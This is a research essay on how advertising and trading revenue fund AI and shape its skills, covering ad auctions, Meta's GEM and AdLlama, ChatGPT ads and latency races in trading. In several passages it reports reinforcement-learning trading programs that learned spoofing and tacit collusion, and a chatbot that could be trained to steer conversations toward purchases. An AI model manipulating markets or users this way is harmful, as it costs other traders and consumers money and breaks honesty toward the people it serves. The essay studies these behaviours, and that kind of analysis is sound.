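OpenAI only recently began selling advertisements. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its annualized advertising revenue was $1 billion in August, $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion, so advertising made up about 4% of it before the holidays and 6% after Cyber Monday.

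The 6% figure may be misleading because an annualised rate assumes that the pace of a short period will last all year, and shops advertise heavily around Cyber Monday and then cut back. A business that runs at a yearly pace of $2 billion for 48 weeks and $3 billion for the other four earns only about $2.1 billion over the year. The 6% also comes from dividing a shopping peak by a total that may cover a quieter period. But the holidays can't explain the doubling between August and the start of the season, so advertising's share may still grow.

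Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has never sold an advertisement. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It comes from subscriptions and usage fees. Five customers provided about a quarter of the revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of it passed through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

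A company that sells no advertisements can still earn money from customers who want an advantage over someone else. If an advertising agency uses Claude to write slogans, or a trading firm uses it to analyse rivals' orders, the payment appears as ordinary metered use. Anthropic's accounts rule out advertising as a direct source of income, but they don't show what its customers do with the models.

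### Who else pays?

Meta and Alphabet together earned roughly $145 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, about five times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned from all sources. The OpenAI figure is a quarter of its annualized revenue, and the Anthropic figure, $16.8 billion, comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Most of the advertising money covers ordinary costs and profit, so the comparison shows only how much Meta and Alphabet could spend.

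Investors have become a comparable source of money for AI. Private investment in American AI companies was $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Alphabet and Meta spent about $92 billion on capital investments that year, some of it unrelated to AI. By June 2026 Anthropic alone had raised $141.1 billion and still held most of it. These investors care about future profits, which for Anthropic would come mainly from businesses that use its models.

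Some of the investors' money still came from advertising. Google owns part of Anthropic, so advertising has helped to fund a lab that doesn't sell advertising. Money also flows the other way. Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, so people who pay for Claude are helping to pay for Google's data centres.

Public research money is now tiny by comparison. The US National Science Foundation, a main funder of American university research, has said it spends more than $700 million a year on AI. Meta made about that much in capital investment every two days in the third quarter of 2026. University grants no longer pay for much of the computing behind the largest models, though governments also invest in companies, as China's did in DeepSeek.

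The timing partly supports the claim. Advertising was among the first markets to pay for AI on a large scale, years before businesses spent billions of dollars on language models. But public research funding came earlier, and most of the money from trading arrived after GPT-3 had shown what a large language model could do.

### What the money bought

DeepSeek is the clearest case of trading money financing AI without much sign that trading influenced how the AI was trained. High-Flyer's profits depended on predicting prices better than other traders. But DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. A program could check those answers, and no one had to lose for the model to score well. DeepSeek then released R1 for anyone to use and modify, including High-Flyer's competitors.

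Much of Google's research was equally general. The transformer was first a better way to translate sentences, and because Google published it, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek could build on it. DeepMind spent years teaching computers to play games, then built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold helped earn two DeepMind researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its predictions help biologists study diseases and have no obvious use in advertising.

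These examples are famous partly because Google and DeepSeek published them. Companies have less reason to publish the systems that choose advertisements or place trades, so the public record probably makes these companies' research look more general than it was. Still, the examples show that profits from advertising and trading can pay for general research on a large scale.

### Do funders still shape general research?

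A company that pays for general research also supplies data, hires the staff and decides which projects continue. In 2018, for example, Facebook researchers trained an image-recognition model on 3.5 billion public Instagram photographs, using people's hashtags as labels. Almost nobody else had so many labelled photographs, and Facebook had them because it ran a popular service paid for by advertising. The data reflected what people post on Instagram, but the model was trained to recognise objects rather than to sell products.

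Trading has sometimes taken staff from AI. In 1993 Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had helped invent statistical machine translation at IBM, left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies and later ran it together. If the number of scientists is fixed, as in Acemoglu's model, language research lost what trading gained. High-Flyer did the opposite when it lent staff to DeepSeek.

In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos compared the topics of AI papers from companies and universities, and found that companies studied a narrower range. The companies focused more on methods that need large amounts of data and computing, and less on health and the social effects of AI. Companies may hire people who already prefer such methods, so the comparison can't show that funding caused the difference. The methods are also as useful for translation as for advertising,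 and narrower research isn't necessarily more adversarial.

Who controls a company probably matters more than where its money was first earned. Trading profits seem to have given DeepSeek more freedom than venture capital would have, because Liang didn't have to promise anyone a product. He kept control in 2026 by investing the most in the first funding round himself, and told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. After the second round, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that attention had turned to how the company would produce commercial results for its new investors.

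Advertising could also influence OpenAI more than its 4% share of revenue suggests, because managers often pay special attention to a fast-growing business. At Meta, advertising directly influenced at least one model, AdLlama, which the company trained on clicks. Meta's accounts don't show how common such cases are, because they group the machines that train general models with those that train advertising systems.

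## Which skills has advertising rewarded?

Advertising has clearly made AI better at predicting what a person will click on or buy. It has also produced at least one language model whose writing people click on more often. There is much less evidence that it has made AI better at changing what people want, partly because advertisers can rarely measure whether an ad has done so.

### How an auction picks an advertisement

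When someone opens Instagram, a program holds an auction for each advertising space in the fraction of a second before the screen fills. Companies differ in the details, but the main steps are similar:

1. The program searches a huge stock of ads and keeps those that might suit the person. It drops any whose advertiser has run out of money or doesn't want to reach people of that age or in that place.
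2. For each remaining ad, a model predicts the chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something.
3. The program multiplies that chance by the advertiser's bid, which is the most the advertiser will pay for a purchase.
4. The ad with the highest score gets the space, and its advertiser pays a price that depends on the runner-up's score.

Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for a purchase, and the model predicts a 1% chance that its ad will lead to one. A furniture shop bids $50, but its ad has only a 0.3% chance. Multiplying each bid by its chance gives the shoe ad a score of $0.20 and the furniture ad $0.15, so the shoe shop wins with the lower bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. The shoe shop could have matched it with a bid of $15, so it pays $15 if the person buys. Many platforms also adjust the scores for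 ad quality, or charge for views or clicks instead of purchases.

A bad prediction costs the platform money. If the real chance of a shoe sale was 0.5%, the platform earns an average of 7.5 cents from the space instead of the 15 it expected, and the furniture ad should have won. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to improve their predictions, and online advertising gives them plenty of data and fast feedback to help them do so.

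### Predicting a purchase and causing one

The prediction in step 2 doesn't distinguish between people the ad persuades and people who would have bought anyway. Suppose a customer has a 1% chance of buying the shoes after seeing the ad and a 0.9% chance without it. If 1,000 such customers see the ad, ten buy, but nine would have bought anyway. If the shop pays $15 for each purchase, it spends $150 to get one extra sale.

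Other customers might have a 0.4% chance of buying if they see the ad and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Among 1,000 of them, the ad causes three extra sales, three times as many as in the previous example. But it scores only $0.08 per customer, so the furniture shop gets the space. A model trained on recorded purchases learns to find likely buyers, who are often not the people an ad would influence most.

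Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis showed how large the difference can be in experiments at eBay published in 2015. In one, eBay stopped paying for search-engine ads shown to people who searched for "eBay". Unpaid search results immediately recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. The researchers then switched off eBay's other search ads on Google in about a third of American media markets, chosen at random. The return on these ads had been estimated at more than 1,600% using ordinary statistical methods. The estimate from the experiment was −63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar.

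eBay's ads won over new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have come anyway. A little-known shop would probably get more from ads than eBay did, since fewer people would find it without them.

Most advertisers don't know which case they are in. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. In the median experiment, the range of plausible returns was more than 100 percentage points wide. With a range that wide, an advertiser might be losing a third of its money or making a large profit. According to a World Bank blog post about the research, only three of the 25 experiments could have distinguished a return of zero from one of 50%.

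Returns to advertising are hard to measure because people's spending varies so much. In a typical case from an earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), a campaign costs 14 cents a person and must raise spending by 35 cents a person to earn a 25% return. The average person spends $7 with the retailer over the period, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars. If the campaign did earn that return, an experiment on 200,000 people would fail to detect its effect about three times in four. An experiment on two million people would nearly always detect it.

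Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is cheaper, but it can mislead badly. In Lewis and Rao's example, an ad that costs half a cent and earns $30 from each extra sale breaks even if it wins over one person in 6,000. Suppose the people who saw it were already 1.1% likely to buy, against 1.0% for everyone else. That small difference is six times as large as the effect the advertiser is trying to measure. (Lewis and Rao put the ratio at 600, which would require a difference of ten percentage points.)

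In a large collection of randomised experiments on Facebook, the median campaign raised purchases and similar outcomes by 5%, so ads can work. But advertisers' ignorance of their ads' effects matters to the claim that competition selects for persuasive AI, because selection depends on feedback. Lewis and Rao argue that because information is scarce, there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise, and they found that similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts. Platforms had excellent feedback on who clicked and bought but poor feedback on whose mind an ad had changed, so they built systems that were good at predicting who would click and buy.

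Better measurement could change this. In 2025 Meta began to let advertisers aim for purchases that would not have happened without the ad, instead of all recorded purchases. A model trained that way would target people whom an ad can sway. They could be people who have never heard of a useful product or people who find a useless one hard to resist.

### Meta's central prediction model

Meta's largest advertising model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), predicts clicks and conversions (purchases, sign-ups and other actions an advertiser wants). It doesn't write ads, despite the word "generative" in its name.

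GEM learns from a chronological record of what each person has done on Meta's services, including their responses to both ordinary posts and ads. It also learns from fixed facts, such as the person's age and location and the ad's format and pictures. If someone has watched three videos about camping and then clicked on an ad for a tent, the order of those events may help GEM predict interest in a sleeping bag. Meta trains GEM to predict what people actually did, and keeps training it on new data because tastes and ads change.

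GEM is too large to score thousands of ads in a few milliseconds, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that do the scoring. The main method is knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce GEM's predictions. This helps because a sales record shows only whether someone bought, while a prediction of 3% shows that someone who didn't buy was fairly close to buying. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a small model learns from them, so Meta adds a component that corrects them using the latest results. The small models also reuse some of GEM's weights and its numerical summaries of people and ads.

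Meta reported that GEM increased conversions by 5% on Instagram and by 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. Those are large gains for a company that earns nearly all its money from ads. But a conversion is only an action that follows an ad, so some of the gain may have come from showing ads to more people who would have bought anyway.

Two engineering reports from August 2026 describe a much bigger effort. GEM now has trillions of weights, most of them in tables that store what the model has learned about particular people, ads and other items, and Meta trained it with four times as much computation as a year earlier. Meta has also split prediction into two stages. A large model processes thousands of a person's past actions in advance and stores a summary. When the person opens the app, a faster model combines the summary with their latest actions and the available ads.

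This design and other improvements have together raised conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, where clicks on ads also rose by 3.5%. Meta also found that accuracy improves by a roughly constant amount each time the computation doubles, with no sign yet of levelling off. Large language models improve in a similar way. The company therefore has a commercial reason to keep spending on a better model of its users' behaviour, despite the diminishing returns from added computation.

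### Training a writer on clicks

AdLlama, which Meta trained to rewrite ads, is a more direct test of whether advertising rewards persuasion, because the model writes the text. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train it on purchases, the result advertisers usually want. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that the difference in purchases between two versions of a text is mostly noise.

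The researchers trained AdLlama's reward model on pairs of texts because a version that predicted each ad's click-through rate directly was poor at telling similar texts apart. They also penalised length because AdLlama tended to write ads that were too long.

In the trial, AdLlama raised the average click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative improvement of 6.7%. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%. There is good evidence that training on clicks works, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The result covers only clicks, so AdLlama may have attracted people who looked at a product and left.

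Advertisers apparently liked AdLlama's suggestions too. Those who had AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads than those who had the older model, though no more ads in total. AdLlama's reward did not account for the fact that advertisers could reject its suggestions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that later versions could also be rewarded for writing texts that advertisers are likely to choose.

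AdLlama learned from a fixed collection of old ads. Jiang and colleagues propose a system that would repeatedly try new kinds of wording, record who clicks and adjust itself. Such a system could find appeals, honest or not, that no human copywriter had used.

### Ads beside a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can learn what someone wants in much more detail than a search engine can. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to plan a walking holiday in Scotland in October and mentions that their boots leak. An advertising system that reads the conversation can infer that they need new boots, even though they haven't searched for any.

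EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI's system makes this kind of match. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find possible ads. A language model that OpenAI trained for this task then interprets the conversation and nominates candidates. Other programs check whether each ad is relevant, likely to interest the user and allowed under OpenAI's rules. An auction sets the placement and price, and a final check can remove an ad that seems inappropriate.

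The auction resembles the one in the shoe example. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, and recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. Advertisers can ask for clicks or conversions. They can also describe the conversations where their product would be useful, but they can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that the company has no plans to show them which prompts led to their ads.

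ChatGPT shows labeled ads below its answers to some users of the free version and of Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI runs the ads on separate models and code from those that write the answers, and its stated principle is that ads don't influence answers. If the company follows this design, an advertiser's bid can't directly affect ChatGPT's advice. Google's ads, by contrast, can appear inside its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, in some countries, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

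Even with separate software, OpenAI has an interest in what its users buy. It could still train ChatGPT to prolong conversations or turn them towards shopping, which would create more chances to show ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether the company has biased an answer towards a product, because they have no access to the training data or methods.

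Chatbots' answers could influence purchases. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 1,536 responses to questions about products. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference, phrased like the paper's title, in 79% of its responses, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, which suggests the chatbots weren't working from a fixed list of favoured brands. But a small bias towards certain brands would be hard to detect among so much variation.

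OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, a format that relies more on persuasion. Someone who clicks on an ad can talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026). A business that judged its agent by sales would have a reason to train it to make sales, as researchers have already done with simulated customers. OpenAI may also rewrite an advertiser's headline to make it more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

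OpenAI revised its rules for ads in ChatGPT four times between March and August 2026, and it now allows some ads for health and financial products (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). People asking about an illness or a debt may be especially easy to exploit, though they may also have the most to gain from a good product.

### When targeting exploits people

A platform that knows which products people will like can also learn which ones they will overrate. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products. The user learns only slowly how good each product is, and some products have "glossiness", features that make them seem better than they are. The platform can't tell glossiness from quality either unless it has enough data on how similar users reacted.

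Whether a platform's use of data helps or harms a shopper depends on how long the shopper takes to notice that an appealing product doesn't work. In a simplified example, a shopper would pay $12 a month for a useless supplement in a handsome bottle, or $10 a month for an effective one in a plain bottle. If the shopper would notice after a month, the platform would gain only $2 by offering the handsome bottle and would then have a disappointed customer. It does better to offer the plain bottle, so its use of data helps the shopper. If the shopper would take two years to notice, the handsome bottle would bring in $48 more than the plain one, and the shopper would spend $288 on a supplement that does nothing.

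In the model, AI benefits users when a product's gloss is short-lived and can harm them when it lasts. More products can make the harm worse, because the platform has more poor but attractive ones to choose from. In Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi cites impulse buying as a real example of a force that platforms can predict and use for gain.

The model shows that exploitation can pay but doesn't measure how often it happens. Some of the strongest evidence from real platforms concerns fraud. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and said that it included too much. According to the documents, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's ad-personalisation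 system treated the click as a sign of interest. A model that predicts clicks will therefore direct scam ads to gullible people if scammers are allowed to bid, even if the company never trained it to find such people.

Reuters found that Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain they were committing fraud, and charged many other advertisers it suspected higher prices. Those prices could discourage scammers, but Meta kept the money from any who paid.

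Platforms funded by advertising also need to keep people looking at the screen, so many rank ordinary posts by how likely people are to react to them. In a 2023 study of about 800 Twitter users, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected with the latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political posts, even though it had selected them for the reactions they were likely to get.

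There is weaker evidence that matching an ad to someone's personality makes it more persuasive. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook ads written for extraverts or introverts, or for more or less adventurous people, led to up to 50% more purchases when shown to the matching group. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson replied that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each ad within a group. The people who saw a matching ad may therefore have already been more likely to buy.

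### When targeting helps people

Targeting can also spare people irrelevant ads and tell them about things they want. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) models a single dominant platform that uses its data to sell targeted ads. The platform profits most by matching each consumer with a suitable product, and sellers offer better quality for the price on the platform than elsewhere. But the platform also uses its superior information to strengthen its bargaining position, so consumers and sellers may not get most of the benefit of an efficient match.

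In Bergemann and Bonatti's model, the platform tells consumers how well a product suits them, while in Acemoglu and colleagues' model it profits from consumers' mistakes. Which model fits better depends largely on how quickly buyers can judge what they have bought. They soon find out whether boots leak, for example, but may never know whether a supplement had any effect.

A large experiment at Meta suggests that targeting data helps advertisers win customers who wouldn't have bought otherwise. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues compared ordinary campaigns with campaigns that couldn't use data from other companies' websites and apps, and measured how many extra customers the ads brought in. The median cost of winning an extra customer was about $44 with the data, and they estimated that losing the data would raise that cost by 37%. The data also helped advertisers win more long-term customers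 per dollar. People who feel tricked don't usually come back, so this result fits better with ads reaching people who find the product useful than with ads creating a flattering impression that soon wears off. A flattering impression that lasts could also explain the result, though, and some of the researchers worked for Meta.

An ad can match a shopper's interests well and still lead them to a worse offer than they would have found themselves. In 2023 Eduardo Abraham Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti compared products in targeted ads with similar products that people could find by searching. The advertised products tended to cost more and to come from lower-quality sellers.

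### Is predicting a customer an adversarial skill?

GEM comes close to opponent modelling, since it predicts what people will do so that Meta can choose what to show them. A walker with leaking boots probably wouldn't mind learning why they were shown an ad for new ones, but a scam victim would mind very much. Similar predictions help both the boot seller and the scammer, so whether the skill works against people depends heavily on which advertisers a platform accepts and which results it rewards.

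GEM's skill also seems hard to transfer outside advertising. Much of what the model has learned concerns particular people and ads on Meta's services, and would be of little use to a chatbot or a program that writes software. Most of the documented borrowing has been by advertising from language models. Meta based GEM's design on large language models, but had to rebuild much of the software used to train such models because it didn't suit advertising data. AdLlama began as Llama 2, and OpenAI further trained a language model to nominate ads.

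## Which skills has trading rewarded?

Traders get much clearer feedback than advertisers, because someone who buys a share and sells it a second later knows exactly what the trade earned. If competition produces adversarial skills anywhere, it should do so in trading. The best-documented result so far is faster equipment. Trading firms have also paid for better forecasts, but there is little public evidence that they have made AI good at reading opponents. Language models have mostly been mediocre traders.

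### A race for an outdated price

Suppose people can buy a share for £10.01 or sell it for £10.00 on either of two exchanges. The offers on the second exchange come from a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and earns the spread, the gap between its two prices. A large order then pushes up the price on the first exchange, where people can now sell for £10.03. For a moment, the market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 on the second exchange. Whoever buys them there and sells them on the first makes £20, because the market maker has sold too cheaply.

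The market maker sees the change as well and sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send messages to accept it. The exchange processes messages about a share one at a time, so only the first succeeds. If five firms try to buy and the market maker is exactly as fast as each of them, it cancels in time one time in six. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that somebody can therefore profit from news even when everyone receives it at the same instant.

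*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the resulting race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had competed. In a hypothetical example, two firms each earn £10 million a year. Faster equipment costs £4 million, and a fast firm takes £6 million from a slow one. The table shows one firm's profit in each case.

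| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays slow** | £10 million | £4 million |
| **Firm buys speed** | £12 million | £6 million |

Buying speed earns the firm an extra £2 million whatever its rival does. But if both buy it, neither is ahead, and each earns £6 million instead of the £10 million each would earn if neither did. Ordinary investors also pay more, because a market maker that expects to lose some races charges a wider spread to cover its losses.

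### Counting the losers

Standard market records show orders that traded, waited or were withdrawn, but not orders that arrived too late, so researchers could see a winning order without knowing there had been a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identifies races from the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include notices of failed attempts. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain 2.2 billion of these messages, covering the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

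The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races the loser had reached the exchange first, but tiny random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, and they mostly took outdated offers from firms outside the group.

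NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) puts the number of races across the 350 companies at 71,000 a day, each worth about £2 on average. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost everyone else about 53 pence on each £10,000 traded. Investors paid a spread of a little over £3 on the same amount, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. Extrapolating to the world's stock markets, they estimated that the races were worth $4.8 billion in 2018, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how strictly one defines a race. Their estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, was $6.5 billion to $7 billion.

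Those figures come from nine weeks of data, now more than a decade old, from one exchange. They rest on the assumption that other countries' exchanges work much like London's, and they leave out currencies, bonds and futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a fixed price). Exchanges rarely share their messages, but blockchains, the public ledgers on which people trade cryptocurrencies, do show failed attempts, as *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) points out. Newer measurements are therefore easier to take in cryptocurrency markets.

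The race for speed has continued in cryptocurrency markets. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked arbitrage on the exchange Binance, where the usual delay between the first and second trades fell from 70–80 thousandths of a second to under 10, while the profit from each sequence of trades shrank. But arbitrageurs can earn more after a market speeds up. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) examined the blockchain Base before and after it cut its processing time from two seconds to a fifth of a second. The arbitrageurs' daily profit before fees fell from $10,200 to $7,200, but the fees they paid to go first fell from $5,700 to $900, so they kept $6,300 a day instead of $4,500.

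### What did the money buy?

Much of the money spent on speed went on microwave links between financial centres, undersea cables, space beside the exchanges' computers and programs built directly into chips. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) reports that the Chicago exchange CME sends out data on a popular futures contract in packets at least 7.5 millionths of a second apart. A trading system that handles each packet faster than that therefore won't develop a queue, however busy the market. Maciejewski's system can update its record of prices in about one millionth of a second.

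This equipment gives its owner an advantage over other traders, but very little of it is AI. A program in a race doesn't need information about who its rivals are or what they believe. It also has no time to work this out, because a large language model usually takes milliseconds to produce one word, hundreds of times as long as a typical race. The speed race probably favours simple programs over sophisticated ones.

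A firm that forecasts prices an hour or a month ahead doesn't have to be first by a microsecond, but it will be wrong much more often than one that competes on speed. Robert Mercer of Renaissance Technologies said the firm was right 50.75% of the time, whereas about four in five of the London races at least broke even. In 2020 Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu tested machine learning on 60 years of American share prices. Their best neural network explained only about 0.4% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns, though that was better than older methods and enough to be valuable if trading costs were low.

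Firms such as High-Flyer, the Chinese fund behind DeepSeek, have used machine learning to forecast, but outsiders can't check how good their models are. The skill involved is finding faint patterns in noisy data. A forecaster's profit may come at another trader's expense, but the same statistical methods can predict the weather or electricity demand.

### Reading other traders

The clearest use for opponent modelling in a market is spotting a large order before it is complete. A pension fund that wants a million shares usually buys them in small pieces to avoid pushing up the price. A program that recognised the first few pieces could buy ahead of the fund and sell to it later at a higher price.

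In a 2019 study of large investors' orders in Sweden, Vincent van Kervel and Albert Menkveld found that fast traders at first took the other side of the orders, which helped the investors. When an order reflected good information and went on for a long time, the fast traders eventually switched to trading in the same direction as the investor. They may have recognised the order or just reacted to the price movement it caused.

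Aquilina and colleagues found a simpler case. In about 12% of their races, the share's own price had moved in the previous ten-thousandth of a second in a way that suggests another trader's order set off the race. A firm that reacts to such an order is making a crude guess about the other trader's motives, betting that they were impatient and didn't know anything new. Before most races the share's own price was steady, so the trigger was probably news from elsewhere, such as a change in a related price.

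Manipulation would be a more worrying skill. Spoofing, a form of manipulation that is illegal in Britain and the United States, means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. In 2022 David Byrd trained a trading program in a simulated market, rewarding it only for profit, and it discovered spoofing by itself. When Byrd added a penalty for spoofing-like behaviour, the program stopped and still made money, though less than before. The experiment shows that rewarding only profit can teach a program to manipulate a market, but the other traders in the simulation were programs that could be fooled repeatedly, and the results don't show whether real firms' systems have learned to spoof.

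### Traders that learn to hold back

Programs might also learn to earn more by competing less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few informed traders know an asset's true value. The other participants are noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news, and a market maker who sets the price after seeing the total of the informed and random orders. Big orders are costly for an informed trader because they push the price towards the asset's true value.

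*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a simpler market of this kind, where the gain from restraint is easy to calculate. Suppose an asset is worth £1 more than the market expects. Two competing traders would each order 0.71 units, which would push the price up by 67 pence on average and earn each of them about 24 pence. If both cut their orders to 0.53 units, the price would rise by only 50 pence, reflecting half of the news instead of two-thirds, and each would earn about 27 pence, an eighth more. But either could earn still more by cheating with a bigger order while the other held back.

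Dou and colleagues let their traders learn by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each trader keeps a table with an estimate of how much each size of order is worth in each situation, and corrects one entry after every trade:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)*

Here *α* is the weight on the latest experience and *ρ* is the weight on future profit. The trader isn't told that it has rivals. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time goes on.

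These traders nonetheless ended up with profits above the competitive level, in two ways. Where there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the traders could tell fairly well from the last price whether everyone had held back. They learned to place small orders after a moderate price movement and large ones after a big movement. A trader who cheated therefore set off a period of fierce competition, as in a human cartel that punishes members for breaking their agreement.

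Where random trading was heavy, the traders held back because of a learning error. Suppose a bold order makes £60 or loses £40 with equal chances, for an average of £10, while a cautious order always makes £8. If the first bold order loses £40, the trader sharply lowers its estimate of what bold orders earn and hardly ever places another. If the order makes £60, the trader keeps placing bold orders until some losses lower its estimate. Bad luck therefore affects the traders' choices for longer than good luck does, and they drift towards caution. Since they all make the same mistake, prices move less against them and they all earn more. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism collusion through "artificial intelligence" and this one collusion through "artificial stupidity".

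Both made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others. An earlier version of the paper reports that the extra profit came mainly from the investors who ignored news in the first case and from the noise traders in the second. It also notes that all the simulated traders used the same algorithm and settings, which makes collusion easier. Real firms may differ more, unless they buy from the same supplier.

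Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement, communication or intent. Tran and Yu's experiment offers a way to test this objection. They copied a running market, forced one trader to cheat in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. In a noisy market the rival didn't react, and cheating was profitable. Traders that maximised only immediate profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, held back even more than the others. With little noise the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

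Most of the restraint in these re-tests was a learning error. Regulators have good reason to care about both mechanisms, because the people on the other side of the trades lose money either way. But the simulations are weak evidence that markets teach AI to outwit opponents. The simulated traders observe the asset's value, the last price, and their own orders and profits, but not their rivals' orders, and some of their most profitable behaviour comes from learning badly.

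### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also put language models into their market. Without special training, the models earned no more than the competitive profit, and none of them punished a cheating rival. Traders run by one model could send each other messages and mostly proposed acting together, but they never made a threat or responded to a betrayal. A very small model trained by reinforcement learning reached cartel-like profits in one market. But it had learned to order exactly the number its instructions gave as the asset's value, and it did the same when trading alone.

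Models have done no better in tests with real share prices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times through three periods of the American stock market: a rally, a slow decline and a crash. No run had a statistically significant "alpha", the return beyond what anyone could have earned by holding a similar mix of shares. The shares the models chose did about as well as random shares from the same industry. The models tended to buy shares in companies with good news, but two models that Wang tested without headlines earned just as much.

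Wang also shows why earlier tests may have looked better. Many of them match news to prices by date, so a program can trade at the day's closing price on a headline that came out that evening. A simple rule for trading on company results seemed to earn 0.32% a trade when tested this way, but lost 0.07% a trade when each headline arrived at its actual time. Models can also have memorized past price movements. Given no data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was right 75% of the time about the direction of shares' movements in 2022.

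More capable models haven't done much better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write strategies for trading Chinese shares. The models could test their ideas on data from 2022 and 2023, and the finished strategies were then run on data from 2024. Only one of the 38 strategies beat the market, returning 18.4% against 17.1%, and that could easily be luck. GPT-6 Astra got the highest overall score mainly by holding cash on three-quarters of trading days, so it avoided a crash early in the year but missed most of the recovery.

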